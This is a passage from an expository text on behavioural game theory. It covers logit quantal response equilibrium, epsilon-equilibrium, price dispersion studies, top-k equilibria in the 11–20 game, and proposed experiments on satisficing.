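Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps the idea that people make mistakes and adds that costlier mistakes are rarer. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the usual version, which is called logit. If action a earns πₐ on average against the other players' actual probabilities, a player chooses it with probability

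P(a) = exp(λπₐ) / Σ exp(λπ_b),

where b runs over all the player's actions. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing a best reply. In equilibrium, the probabilities that players respond to are the ones their responses produce. As λ goes to infinity, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1, so in a quantal response equilibrium a player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 27 percent for λ = 1 and 5 percent for λ = 3. An ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.27 allows any probability of cooperation from 0 to 27 percent, because a flat tolerance only limits the average loss. Quantal response equilibrium gives each action a definite probability. It also has no cutoff, so a player sometimes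 makes even a mistake that greatly lowers their payoff. Like ε, λ depends on the units of payoff.

The theory explains the direction of the matching-pennies results more easily than their size. If column players choose Left slightly too often in the 320-cent game, Top becomes the better choice, and most row players take it. But if both players have the same λ, the share of Top rises from 50 percent at λ = 0 to a maximum of about 85 percent and then falls back towards 50, while the observed share was 96 percent. Under the same assumption, the share of Bottom in the 44-cent game reaches at most about 65 percent, compared with the observed 92.

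Some column players may have chosen Left to be generous, since giving up 40 cents gave the other student 280 cents more. Levine reports that adding altruistic players makes the theory fit the 320-cent game well but explains only about half of the result in the 44-cent game.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the analyst can choose the errors freely. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes that the errors for different actions are independent and identically distributed. A player with two actions must then choose the better one at least half the time. Using the same λ for several versions of a game restricts the theory further.

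Experience does not always bring people to equilibrium. Fewer than 10 percent of subjects end the centipede game, a relative of the take-or-pass game, at the first opportunity, although every Nash equilibrium requires it. More subjects end it early when the potential payoffs reach thousands of dollars, which is consistent with people tolerating a fixed dollar loss. In the seminar slides *Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics*, Levine argues that the real puzzle in this game is that people drop out too soon.

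The slides cover 29 treatments of nine games, with players who had played at least nine times. Levine concludes that variants of Nash equilibrium do poorly in a wide variety of experiments, even after play has settled. He proposes a model with equal numbers of selfish players, players who act more or less at random, and ethical players who try to bring about the best outcome for the group. The ethical players will give up at most $1.00 in total over all paid rounds. Because they accept a lower payoff in order to help the group, the model predicts which of the slightly worse actions they will take, which ε alone does not.

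### Prices in the laboratory and online

When identical sellers compete and customers always buy from the cheapest, Nash equilibrium predicts that prices fall to cost. But actual prices for the same product vary a good deal. Using two laboratory experiments and data from a price-comparison site, Baye and Morgan (2004) found in *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet* that slight departures from full rationality are enough to explain this variation.

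An example shows why a small tolerance has such a large effect. Two sellers with no costs compete for a customer who will pay up to $100. Suppose each picks a price at random between $10 and $100, with a 10/p chance of charging more than any price p below $100 and a one-in-ten chance of charging exactly $100. Any price below $100 earns an average of $10, because a higher price wins the customer proportionally less often. A price of $100 earns an average of only $5, because it wins half the sale if the other seller also charges $100 and nothing otherwise. Each seller therefore averages $9.50 and could get at most $10. A tolerance of 50 cents thus allows prices from $10 to $100, although both sellers would charge nothing in the Nash equilibrium.

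Baye and Morgan fitted ε-equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium to laboratory prices. Bazenkov, Glamozdina and colleagues (2023) report in *Verification of Bounded Rationality Models of Price Dispersion on an Online Marketplace* that both models fitted better with two sellers than with three or four, and that the experiments could not establish which model was better. They then tested both models on 2015 prices for 30 household appliances from a Russian marketplace and found no support for ε-equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium predicted average prices well and the spread of prices accurately in about half of the periods. The test treats each moment as a separate one-off game, which is questionable for shops that can watch each other's prices for months.

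### Ranked replies and the 11–20 game

Subjects in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment mostly made high requests, whereas pure ε-equilibrium with a tolerance between 8 and 17 shekels predicts low ones. Pradelski and Tarbush note that the results are consistent with top-k equilibria for k up to 4. At k = 4, the top-k equilibria are all pairs of requests from 17 to 20 except (17, 17).

The match is weak evidence for ranked replies, because the mixed Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium also predict mostly high requests. Subjects chose without knowing the other player's request, so someone who asked for 17 may have been trying to undercut an expected 18 rather than settling for a fourth-best reply to 20. The Halving game distinguishes these explanations, because a player who starts from 10 and reasons one step ahead requests 5, and further steps lead to 2 and then 1, whereas the only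 top-2 equilibrium is for both to request 10.

Pradelski and Tarbush also offer a test that uses records of the actions available to each player and the actions everyone chose, so the researcher does not need to know the players' payoffs. For each player, the researcher groups the occasions on which the others made the same choices, then checks whether one ranking of the player's actions in each group would place every choice among the k best available.

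Suppose Row faces the same action of Column's three times and, with A, B and C available each time, picks each once. One of the three must be her worst, so no ranking makes all her choices first or second best, and her choices are inconsistent with k = 2. If she had picked only A and B, a ranking with C last would fit. For larger records, a procedure builds the ranking from the bottom up, starting with the actions she never chose. It then repeatedly adds any action that she chose only when enough of the available alternatives were already ranked below it. If it can place every action, the data are consistent with k. The procedure runs quickly and can also find the smallest k that fits.

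The test needs data in which the same player faces the same behaviour from opponents but has different sets of actions to choose from. Pradelski and Tarbush wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, no such data were available. Experimenters could instead induce preferences with money, but the existing data sets that Pradelski and Tarbush examined have too few actions per player. With three actions, for example, k = 2 excludes only the worst reply and k = 3 excludes nothing.

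### Raising the best alternative

An experiment could separate these notions by raising the payoff of a player's best alternative while keeping her current payoff the same. Suppose a computer plays a known, fixed action, and a subject has settled on a reply that is not her best. If the experimenter then raises the payoff of the best reply, a subject with a fixed target or a top-k rule keeps her reply, while one with a flat tolerance switches once the gap exceeds ε. Under logit quantal response, she switches more often as the gap grows, with no threshold. Adding several replies slightly better than hers would distinguish a top-k rule from a fixed target, because only the subject with the top-k rule would switch.

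Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games approximate this experiment. A row player who is satisfied with 80 cents has no reason to respond when the prize at (Top, Left) rises from 80 cents to 320, so the share choosing Top should have stayed near 48 percent. It rose to 96 percent. When the prize was lowered to 44 cents, Top could never satisfy this player, and 92 percent chose Bottom. A fixed target of 80 cents therefore explains the response to the lower prize but not to the higher one. To explain both, the target would have to rise when a larger prize appears, as the stopping levels in Caplin and colleagues' experiment rose with longer lists.

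Simon's explanation for satisficing, that searching for something better takes effort, fits the students who had to work through calculations but not those who could see every payoff in matching pennies. An experimenter could test this explanation by offering the same improved alternative in two forms, as a plain number and as a long calculation. If subjects switch to the plain number but don't work through the calculation, they are satisficing to avoid the effort. If they pass up the plain number too, they are content with what they have.
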